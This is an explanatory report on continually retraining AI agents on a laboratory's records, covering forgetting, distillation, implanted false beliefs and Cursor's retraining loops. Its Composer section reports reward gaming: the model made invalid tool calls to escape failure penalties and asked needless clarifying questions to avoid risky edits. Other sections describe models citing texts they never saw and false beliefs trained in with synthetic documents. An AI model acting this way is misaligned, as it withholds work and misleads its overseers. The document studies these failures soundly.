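Many useful conclusions depend on combining facts from different documents. For example, if a log shows that file 23 came from the old conversion script, and someone in the chat thread warns that the script garbles text, then file 23 is suspect.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this kind of inference with invented people. They taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data contained 30 versions of each question and answer, and worked examples of how to combine such facts for 450 other couples. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, answered questions about the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps, but did no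 better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

A language model calculates in layers, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer before it can look up her birthplace in a later one. The researchers then tried to enforce this order by training the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into the later ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. They suspect the model stores "Hay" in one form as an answer but needs it in another form to look something up. Writing the name down solves this because the model can then read it like any other text.

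Models could combine the two facts without written steps, at least sometimes, when both had appeared in the same training document. They also did so for about 20% of questions when one fact was new and the other was common knowledge from pretraining, such as the creator of a programming language.

Agents usually write out their reasoning, which makes this limit less serious for them. But they still have to look for a connection, and an agent choosing from several hundred files is unlikely to stop at file 23 to work out which script produced it. Expansion could put the conclusion in the training text in advance, but EntiGraph never combines documents, so it can't link a log to a chat thread unless the laboratory puts the related records together first. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists both reversal and combining two facts as basic weaknesses.

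### More invented answers

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less reliable about what it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested all the copies on separate questions.

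The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a copy had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. With more training, it learned the unknown facts too, and its other answers got worse. The copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the original model had always answered correctly, its score fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

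The decline was regular enough for a simple formula:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. By this formula, a model that has learned a set of known facts completely scores about 44%, and one that has learned a set of unknown facts completely scores about 29%.

Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training data. Neither suits the retraining loop, because the unknown facts are what the laboratory wants the model to learn.

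Their experiment used bare questions and answers, and expanded documents seem to do less harm. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise the training articles from memory and counted the false claims. As the summaries got longer, the model trained on the original texts made many more false claims, while the model trained on EntiGraph's texts made only a few more, at a rate similar to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test covered only the new material, so it doesn't show whether the model became less reliable about what it already knew.

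The mistakes that remain can be hard to spot. When Lin and colleagues asked one of their poorly performing intermediate models who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year according to the same document. A laboratory has thousands of runs with similar names and settings, so an agent might easily give the cause of one run's failure as the cause of another's. Newly learned answers can also become more probable in unrelated contexts, according to evidence cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). An agent that has learned about the old script might blame it for crashes it didn't cause.

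### How firmly a model holds a trained-in claim

An agent that knows about the faulty files also has to hold on to that knowledge when a user or another agent insists that the data is fine. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this with 24 false claims. Some were plausible news items, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including imitation news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried persuasive prompts that stated the claim and a method that edits particular weights directly.

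Training and prompting both led the model to use a claim in its work. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F applied it when writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the claim over four turns, prompted models often gave it up, while trained models usually kept it, except for the most absurd claims. Warning the trained model that somebody had just fine-tuned it on something false made little difference. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, more time to think also made little difference. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout.

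*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) confirms the contrast with a stronger form of prompting, which first trains a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but in long arguments models still abandoned the prompted claims more often than claims trained in with 10,000 documents each.

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models usually began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to make a model repeat the claim when asked directly, but the team needed many different kinds of documents to make it use the claim in estimates and other indirect reasoning. An ordinary fact about a script that was not in the model's earlier training data may require less text, because the claims in these experiments contradicted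 or competed with what the model had already learned.

The warning about the script is plausible and contradicts nothing the model has already learned, so it should stick about as well as the easiest claims in these tests. It should stick just as well if the engineer was wrong. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found little difference in how firmly the claims stuck. This suggests that a hasty guess in a chat thread would stick as well as a careful investigation if the laboratory expanded both in the same way, so the filter step has to separate them.

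A correct warning can also go out of date. If somebody repairs the script's other files by converting them again, agents trained on the old thread may keep rejecting good data and argue with anyone who objects. The laboratory could train the agents on the correction too, since the method overwrote plausible claims about past events, but that might require thousands more documents.

The models also tended to bring up a claim where it didn't belong. The web pages reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a special marker that the training program didn't score.

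### What the agent would know about the faulty file

These experiments suggest roughly the following results if the laboratory trained its model on the commit, the chat thread and the logs of which files the script produced. These are predictions, since nobody has run this test on a laboratory's real records.

| What the agent needs to know | Trained on the original records | Trained on expanded records |
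|---|---|---|
| What did the old script do to file 17? | Perhaps, if the question resembles the message | Probably |
| Which script damaged file 17? | Probably not, if the message names the script first | Probably, if the new texts use both orders |
| Why does the code skip file 17? | Probably not, if the reason is only in the chat thread | Probably, if the laboratory expanded the commit and thread together |
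| Is file 23, from the same script, safe to use? | Probably not | Probably, if the new texts connect the file with the warning or the agent works through the steps |
| Should somebody repeat the failed run? | No reliable answer | No reliable answer |

Expansion helps most with the line that skips file 17. An agent tidying the code may not check why the line is there, so it has to connect the line with the warning unprompted. The smart-oven example suggests that a model can use a fact in this way if the fact appeared in enough different settings in its training data. The laboratory might therefore generate code reviews, incident reports and planning notes that involve the script, as well as questions and answers about it.

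For the failed run, however, expansion could make things worse. If the laboratory asks a language model to write about how the run and the fix are connected, the model may well write that the fix made it possible to try the run again. If many synthetic documents repeated that guess, the agent would learn it as a fact. It might then repeat the run and defend the decision if questioned.

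## Does each round of training damage what the model could already do?

Teaching an agent all about file 17 can easily make it worse at programming or following instructions, because a model uses the same weights for everything. The agent would then be of little use, even though it knew the file. GfG lost some of Gemini's general ability in a single round of training, and every round of a retraining loop would carry the same risk.

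### An assistant trained on a company's own documents

In its October 2025 post on distillation, Thinking Machines describes training an assistant on internal company documents. The company started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had already gone through post-training. It tested the model with questions about the documents and with IF-eval, a benchmark that measures how well a model follows instructions.

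Replay would normally use some of Qwen's original training data, but Thinking Machines didn't have it. Instead, it took a public collection of chat prompts, had Qwen3-8B answer them, and mixed the answers in with the documents. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved Qwen3-8B's chat abilities less well, so for this purpose, similarity to the model's own behaviour mattered more than using a stronger model.

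The figures are percentages.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41 | 83 |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the model's score on them but nearly halved its score for following instructions. The model behaved worse even when answering questions about the documents. Mixing in chat data prevented 34 of the 40 points of damage but lowered the knowledge score by seven points. *Krutrim LLM* (2025), which describes a model for Indian languages, recommends starting with 25% original data and adjusting the share according to how much the model forgets.

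The instruction-following score fell during training with every mixture, even one consisting entirely of chat. It recovered slightly as the learning rate came down, but never returned to its original level.

Distillation, the last stage, then recovered four of the six points that were still missing. It also raised the score on questions about the company's documents from 36% to 41%, although it used only general chat prompts and a teacher model that had never seen the documents. The model had probably learned some of the facts already and became better at using them in its answers.

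Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model learned less and still forgot how to follow instructions. Freezing the original weights doesn't preserve the model's behaviour, because the adapter takes part in the calculation for every prompt, including those unrelated to the documents.

In another test, the company trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers to the chat prompts. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, although the training should have changed nothing, since on average the answers match what the model would write anyway. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch of answers differs slightly from that average by chance, and that training shifts the model towards the batch. The remaining answers, which an earlier version of the model wrote, then no longer match its current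 behaviour. A laboratory therefore can't assume that agent transcripts are harmless training material just because its own model wrote them.

### How on-policy distillation restores lost behaviour

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. Ordinarily, the student learns to imitate text that the teacher has generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. When Thinking Machines used this method to repair its assistant, the student was the model after training on the documents, and the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B.

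1. The student answers a general prompt, such as a request to summarise an article in three bullet points.
2. The teacher receives the same prompt and the student's answer, and calculates how probable it would have found each token. It doesn't write an answer of its own, so this takes little computing.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities for each token. If the student gave the token a higher probability than the teacher did, the token gets a penalty. If the student gave it a lower one, the token gets a reward.
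4. The program adjusts the student's weights to make penalised tokens less likely and rewarded ones more likely. The student then answers the next prompts with its new weights.

The quantity that this procedure reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = E[log P_student(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − log P_teacher(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)].

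E is the average over text the student writes, and xₜ is the token at position t. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is the difference of the logarithms, log 10, or about 2.3. If the student gives a token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the difference is about −1.1, which counts as a reward. The average reaches zero only when the two models agree.

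This avoids the problem in the experiment with Qwen3-32B's own answers. The student keeps generating new text, so the training material always reflects its current behaviour, and the fixed teacher keeps training it towards the same target.

On-policy distillation can't easily teach a fact that the student would never produce, since the teacher only scores what the student generates. Learning new facts and restoring lost behaviour therefore have to be separate phases. Thinking Machines proposes training on new documents, restoring the lost behaviour with an earlier version of the model as teacher, and repeating both steps when more documents arrive, but it tested only one cycle. The method is attractive for a retraining loop because restoring needs only an old checkpoint and some general prompts. The laboratory wouldn't have to repeat the reinforcement learning that originally taught the behaviour,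 and prompts unrelated to the documents seem to leave the new knowledge in place.

The choice of teacher would matter over many rounds. The assistant ended with an instruction-following score of 83% instead of 85%. If each round used the previous round's model as its teacher and lost the same proportion again, the score would be about 64% after twelve rounds. Keeping the original model as the teacher should prevent this, because every round would train the student to match the original behaviour. But the original model lacks the skills the student has gained since, so using it as the teacher could remove those skills if the prompts call for them.

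### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, and it too does relatively little damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. As the models trained by reinforcement learning got better at the new task, their scores on those benchmarks barely changed. The fine-tuned models reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much of what they could do before. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

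The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that a task usually has many good solutions, some closer than others to what the model already does. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it tends to find a solution nearby. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever solution the examples contain, even if it is far from what the model already does.

The researchers measured this distance as

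E[KL(original model ‖ new model)],

averaged over prompts from the new task. It predicted forgetting well. In a small experiment with images it accounted for 96% of the variation between models, and in the language models for 71%. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34 to 58% in the image experiment. This may help to explain why LoRA protected the Thinking Machines assistant so poorly, since it restricts the change to the weights and not directly the change in behaviour.

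In the image experiment, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also worked out which training examples would teach the model to solve the new task perfectly with the smallest possible change in its predictions. Fine-tuning on those examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So other methods can protect old skills as well as reinforcement learning does if they keep the model's predictions close to the original ones. A laboratory could use the size of the change as an early warning of forgetting, because measuring it requires only the new training material, not a test of every old skill. It is unknown whether the relationship between this change and forgetting holds in the largest models.

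Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning shapes a model's behaviour but doesn't teach new knowledge well. It can only reinforce correct answers that the model already gives sometimes. An agent would have to name file 23 by luck before a reward could teach it that the file is suspect. *RL's Razor* trained models in skills and did not test whether they could learn new facts. Reinforcement learning may therefore be better for teaching a laboratory's working practices, such as how its agents track down a fault, than the contents of its chat threads.

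Teaching a model a new fact unavoidably changes some of its predictions. If the original model would almost never answer "file 17", training has to make that answer much more probable. The laboratory can try to limit how much else changes.

### Learning from a better-informed copy of itself

Self-distillation attempts to do this in a single phase. It again uses a student and a teacher, but the teacher is a copy of the student with extra material in its context window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. For the faulty file, the student might receive only the question "Which other files could have the same fault?" The teacher would receive the question together with the chat thread and a good answer. The student writes an answer, the teacher marks each token, and training reduces

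KL(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x, c)),

where x is the question, y the answer and c the extra material. SDFT thus turns what the model picks up from its context window into a lesson for the weights.

The teacher's predictions also stay fairly close to the original model's. In a test on tool use, the model solved 42% of the tasks unaided and all of them when shown a demonstration. The demonstration shifted its predictions about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

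The same paper independently tests the restoring step that Thinking Machines proposed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and then distilled the original model's behaviour back into it. The figures are percentages, and the average covers six general benchmarks, including instruction following.

| Method | Chemistry | General benchmarks, average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
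| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then restoring | 66.0 | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |

Restoring recovered a little over half of the average loss and less than half of the loss in instruction following. It recovered about 81% of the average loss after training on tool use and about 45% after training on medical questions. Thinking Machines had more encouraging results, but its assistant had lost only six points when distillation began because the chat data had prevented most of the damage. Restoring seems to work better alongside replay than in place of it. The comparison may also somewhat exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning, because the team chose each method's settings for the best score on the new task, and gentler settings might have preserved more.

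SDFT did better on both counts, although it still lost 7.5 points in instruction following after the chemistry training. When the team used SDFT to teach one model three skills in succession, the model kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on earlier skills fell quickly whenever training moved to the next one.

SDFT also taught the model new facts. The training material came from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen. The model answered 9% of questions with every detail correct after continued pretraining on the articles, 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers about them, and 89% after SDFT. The last result was close to the 91% that the original model scored when given the right article. On questions that depended on the facts only indirectly, such as which countries needed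 international aid, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%.

Part of that success came from the worked answers given to the teacher. When the teacher was given only the article, strict accuracy fell from 89% to 75%. A laboratory would need reliable answers about its own records, and whoever writes them must already know why the engineer skipped the file. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations and ordinary conversations to future work, and these make up much of a laboratory's archive.

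The method also takes about two and a half times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with three billion parameters, but beat it by four points with seven billion and seven points with 14 billion. The gain probably grows with size because larger models learn more from material in their context window and so make better teachers. If the trend continues, a leading laboratory's models should benefit more, though all three models tested are very small by current standards.

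When the teacher used the student's latest weights, it changed too quickly and training became unstable, because small accidental changes fed back on themselves. A fixed teacher was stable but held back progress, so the team used a running average of the student's recent weights. *iSDFT* (2026) objects that SDFT treats the teacher's prediction as the complete solution for every token. This gives the new material as much influence as possible, when a laboratory might prefer to accept only part of the change.

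### Harm to models that reason at length

A related form of self-distillation has damaged reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on mathematics problems, giving the teacher the full solution. All five then did worse on competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, while the score of OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model, fell by only about 1%.

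The cause appears to be that the teacher can see the solution. A model solving a hard problem often writes "but wait" or "maybe" and goes back to check something. The teacher has little reason to do this, so it gives such words a very low probability, and training penalizes the student for writing them. In one correct answer, the teacher's probability for the word "but" was several hundred thousand times lower than the student's. Students trained this way wrote shorter answers with fewer signs of checking. At limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens they did as well as the original models or better, but they lost the advantage that the original models gained from thinking for longer.

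Kaur and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation itself caused the loss of accuracy. When they trained the smallest model with a larger teacher that had no access to the solutions, the model's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher had the solutions, the score fell to 35.0% instead. This supports the restoring step, in which the teacher has no information that the student lacks, but casts doubt on self-distillation for reasoning models. The team doesn't claim to have proved that the loss of hesitation caused the loss of accuracy.

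SDFT had seemed to work on a reasoning model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions and raised its score from 31.2% to 43.7%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. But they tested that model on the subject it had just been trained on. They ran their six general benchmarks on other models, and those benchmarks, which cover things like common sense, factual knowledge and short programs, would probably not reveal whether a model had begun to end its reasoning too early on hard problems. Kaur and colleagues tested only mathematics and did not study continual learning, so their result doesn't show that SDFT would fail on a laboratory's records. It does mean the test step needs some problems that take tens of thousands of tokens to solve, since such problems are common in AI research.

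Some changes to the training method partly reduce the damage. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution. Turning the chain of thought off during training and back on afterwards kept one model's average score almost unchanged. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Steering the Teacher*, 2026) adjust the teacher's internal calculations so that it discourages reconsideration less. This gave better accuracy than plain self-distillation and returned the rate of reconsideration to its original level.

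Their method also reduced a second fault, in which the student justifies a step by citing a reference it can't see. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had noticed something similar in models that began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. In a laboratory, an agent with this fault might cite a chat thread it hasn't read, and a colleague could easily take the citation as proof that it had checked.

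### Continuing from the last checkpoint or starting afresh

The laboratory can use any of these methods in two ways when retraining. It can continue from the last checkpoint, training it on the new records and some older material as replay. Or it can go back to the same clean checkpoint every time and train it on the whole archive, including the latest records.

Continuing to train the same model takes less computation than starting afresh. Suppose the archive grows by the same amount each month. After a year, a laboratory that trained only on new records would have processed twelve months' worth, apart from replay. One that started afresh on the whole archive every month would have processed 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months' worth, or six and a half times as much. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) compared the two approaches with image classifiers that had to learn new categories in repeated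 steps. The continuously trained model matched the accuracy of models trained from scratch at each step and used significantly less computation in total. However, recognising a new kind of object is far simpler than absorbing a laboratory's records, and the experiment started from scratch, whereas a laboratory would start from a capable general model.

When each round starts from the original weights, the model may still forget something while learning the archive, but that damage doesn't carry over into the next round. The laboratory can also correct outdated warnings in its records before retraining, so the new model never learns them, whereas a model that continues from the last checkpoint would have to unlearn them.

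But a fresh start also discards skills that earlier versions learned from practice. On-policy distillation may recover them with little computing. In one mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach the original. The student reached its teacher's level in a seventh to a tenth as many training steps, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computing. A laboratory could try this after each fresh start, using last month's model to teach skills and the corrected archive to supply facts.

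Google's method for GfG suits fresh starts, because it adds internal data before Gemini's training is finished. A laboratory could also combine the approaches by making small updates to the current model and periodically replacing it with a newly trained one. The right interval between replacements would depend on how quickly damage from the updates builds up.

### Experiments with several rounds

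*ABot-ER* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing repeated rounds of training with a single pass. It describes six successive rounds of post-training for a model that reasons about physical tasks, and compares the result with a model trained from the same ancestor in a single pass on the same final data. The six-round model had received five times as much post-training by then, so the comparison can't separate the effect of working in rounds from the effect of more training. The early rounds also consisted largely of repairs, such as making output formats consistent and removing test material from the training data, whereas a laboratory's rounds would mostly add knowledge.

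A loop raises a further problem, because more and more of its training material comes from its own agents. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses this mathematically and concludes that a relatively small amount of real data keeps repeated training stable. To see why, suppose that a share r of the training data in every round comes from a fixed source with distribution R, and the rest from the current model Pₜ. If the next model matches its training data exactly, then

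Pₜ₊₁ = rR + (1 − r)Pₜ.

Each round of training multiplies the gap between the model and the fixed source by 1 − r, where r is the fraction of the data that is real. If a quarter of the data is real, about 6% of the gap remains after ten rounds.

The result holds only if the model matches its data exactly and every relevant kind of text stays in the mixture. With no real data, the formula predicts that the model will stay the same, yet Qwen3-32B got worse when it trained on its own answers. Limited samples and imperfect training cause damage that the formula leaves out. The fixed source also has to be good, because the model will converge just as firmly on the source's mistakes.

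Damage over several rounds may not show up in ordinary scores. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tested a method in which a model repeatedly updates itself with new knowledge. Over four rounds, the model's outputs became much less varied, because training had concentrated on a few choices that had earned high rewards before. In some versions, accuracy was still higher in the fourth round than in the first, despite the loss of variety. A laboratory that checked only accuracy would have approved those models, and its agents might then have kept proposing the same experiments.

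## How fast could the loop run?

Some companies already retrain and redeploy a model several times a day, so damage that builds up each round could become serious within a week. The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The loops described here ran under the old name.

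### Cursor Tab: a new version every two hours

Tab is Cursor's model for predicting a developer's next edit while they type. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trained it on developers' reactions.

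In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for opportunities to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

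The training is on-policy, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect fresh reactions to its suggestions. Jain says this takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per cycle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

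### One cycle of Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for it:

1. Cursor puts a checkpoint into use, and the editor logs how developers respond to its work.
2. Cursor's data systems collect billions of tokens of these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
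3. The training program calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant losses, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margins of error or how many cycles separated the versions. The gains are small compared with GfG's 16.8% lead in code survival, but the two companies measured different things and started from different models.

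Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a model with a 20% chance of completing a task scores −0.6 on average when it tries, but it can avoid the penalty by making an invalid call, which removes the example. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted them as failures.

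The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the developer to clarify the request. Some requests do need clarifying, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab can also avoid a penalty by staying silent, which earns zero, but Cursor wants Tab to do that when it is unsure, whereas an agent that avoids difficult work is much less useful.

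Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain. But users only complain about faults they notice. Developers soon notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but a researcher might be pleased with a clear, confident summary that gets an experiment wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which examines small models that learn from their users, cites earlier evidence that optimising a stand-in for the real goal eventually makes results worse. A loop that runs several times a day could reach that point in days.

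### What user reactions can teach

Composer's loop teaches behaviour and was not designed to teach facts about a company. If an agent deletes the line that skips file 17 and the engineer puts it back, the model gets a low reward for the deletion. After enough similar cases, it may become more careful with odd-looking lines. But the reward carries no information about the conversion script, so the model is no more likely to identify file 23 as a possible problem. Cursor hopes to tailor Composer to individual organisations, but Jackson and colleagues are referring to differences in the organisations' coding patterns, which are also habits.

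The engineer's reply may be more informative than her action. If she writes "Leave that line alone, the old script garbled the file", the message contains the missing fact. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training on such messages by self-distillation, where only the teacher sees the user's reply. Training on real conversations this way improved scores for alignment and instruction following without harming other abilities. Those scores don't measure whether a model remembers what its users told it.

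*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the retraining loop. Its method extracts knowledge from records of the model's work, trains the model on that knowledge, deploys the new version and repeats. This could teach the model more than a reward does, but each round needs an extra step to turn raw records into lessons.

A laboratory would also have far fewer reactions to learn from than Cursor. If 2,000 employees each responded to an agent 50 times, they would produce 100,000 reactions a day. Tab handled that many requests every 22 seconds. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from users so noisy that training needed large batches to make progress. Agent tasks are more informative than Tab suggestions, and a laboratory could add automatic outcomes such as test results. Even so, it might need days to collect as much signal as Cursor collects in an hour.

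### How much computing a round takes

Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. Each weight needs about two operations per token to calculate a prediction and four to work out the adjustments. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is smaller than the total number of weights. For Composer 2, N is 32 billion out of 1.04 trillion, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

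Suppose a laboratory's model uses 50 billion weights per token and the laboratory produces 10 billion tokens of records a day, equivalent to about 80,000 books of 300 pages. One pass over a day's records takes

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10²¹ operations.

A reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, the round takes about 2,100 GPU-hours, or just over two hours on 1,000 GPUs. It costs about $6,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

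Training on a trillion tokens, the size of GfG's training set, takes a hundred times as much computing, or about 208,000 GPU-hours. That would take nearly nine days on 1,000 GPUs or 21 hours on 10,000. The largest computing centres could do it much faster. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, use Colossus 2, which Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes as equivalent to a million H100s.

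Expanding the records can multiply these figures. If the laboratory rewrote all 10 billion tokens at 350 times their original length, as Yang and colleagues did with their text, training on a day's records would take about 730,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 30,000 GPUs running all day. Generating the text would take additional GPU-hours. But most of the archive is code and logs, which don't need to be expanded. If the chat threads and written decisions came to 10 million tokens a day, expanding only those would add 3.5 billion tokens and about 730 GPU-hours of training.

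Replay adds to the total too. Reinforcement learning needs computing both to generate the model's attempts and to train on them, though Cursor gets many of those attempts from its customers' ordinary sessions. The formula also ignores failed runs and idle hardware. Even if these factors doubled or tripled the estimate, a laboratory could still run the daily updates imagined in *AI 2027*.

### Getting new weights into use

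Distributing the new model can also be quick. Yandex Music, a streaming service, continuously retrains a model that chooses the next track. According to the Sona Team's *Sona Technical Report* (2026), new weights go into use every 10 minutes. The median time from a play or skip to an updated model is 45 minutes, including a 15-minute window in which the system groups events into listening sessions. A loop can therefore produce new versions at much shorter intervals than a single lesson takes to pass through it, because several batches are in progress at once.

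A music recommender is much simpler than an AI agent, but large language models can also receive new weights quickly. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor sent only the differences between successive versions to the computers running the model. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights would take up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. The compressed differences took up only a few gigabytes, and clusters in the United States and Europe used them to rebuild the new version.

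### The slower steps

Filtering internal records takes longer than filtering plays and skips, because somebody may have to establish whether a record is true. Programs can remove duplicates and passwords quickly, and a model of the same size could read a day's records using about a third of the computing needed to train on them. But if one person can check a 300-page book in a day, the hypothetical laboratory would need 80,000 people to check each day's records. Staff could realistically review only a sample and the records with the largest consequences, such as a warning from which the laboratory is about to generate thousands of documents. Even this review might take a day or two, since the person who knows whether the warning is correct may be busy or away.

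Turning records into practice tasks also needs care. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to rebuild it, and the original tests check the result. On one task, Composer used a leftover cache file to work out a deleted function's signature. On another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library's interface. A laboratory that turned the repair of the crashed run into a task would have to remove every copy of the engineer's fix that the model could find.

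Training may then damage the model's other abilities, and restoring them by distillation adds another training run. The model must then be tested. Coding tests can be quick because many tasks can run at the same time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives an average of 6.7 minutes per task for Composer 2.5 on one index of coding benchmarks. But testing whether an agent can manage a three-day experiment takes three days.

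Small losses are also difficult to detect. On a test of 500 tasks, a model that solves 60% of them has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

A loss of 0.1 points per round would be too small to detect in this noise. But a five-hour loop runs almost 34 times a week, so the weekly loss would exceed three points. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss this decline. The laboratory would also need to compare each checkpoint with one from several weeks earlier, and to run the tests more than once, as Cursor does to reduce variance.

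Tests need updating as well. Cursor regularly writes new versions of CursorBench because developers give their agents larger and more varied jobs. A laboratory would need new questions in every round, because earlier tests could not cover what it had just learned about the conversion script. Safety testing each new model would add more time, especially if people have to read the agent's transcripts, and a serious finding would stop the loop until somebody dealt with it.

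Companies also often release a new model in stages. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla in late June 2026 and became public on 8 July, as PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* reports. On that day it was available in Cursor but not yet in the European Union, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A laboratory that retrains a model only for its own agents has no public launch to prepare, but it could still give the new version to a few projects first so that a fault doesn't reach every project at once.

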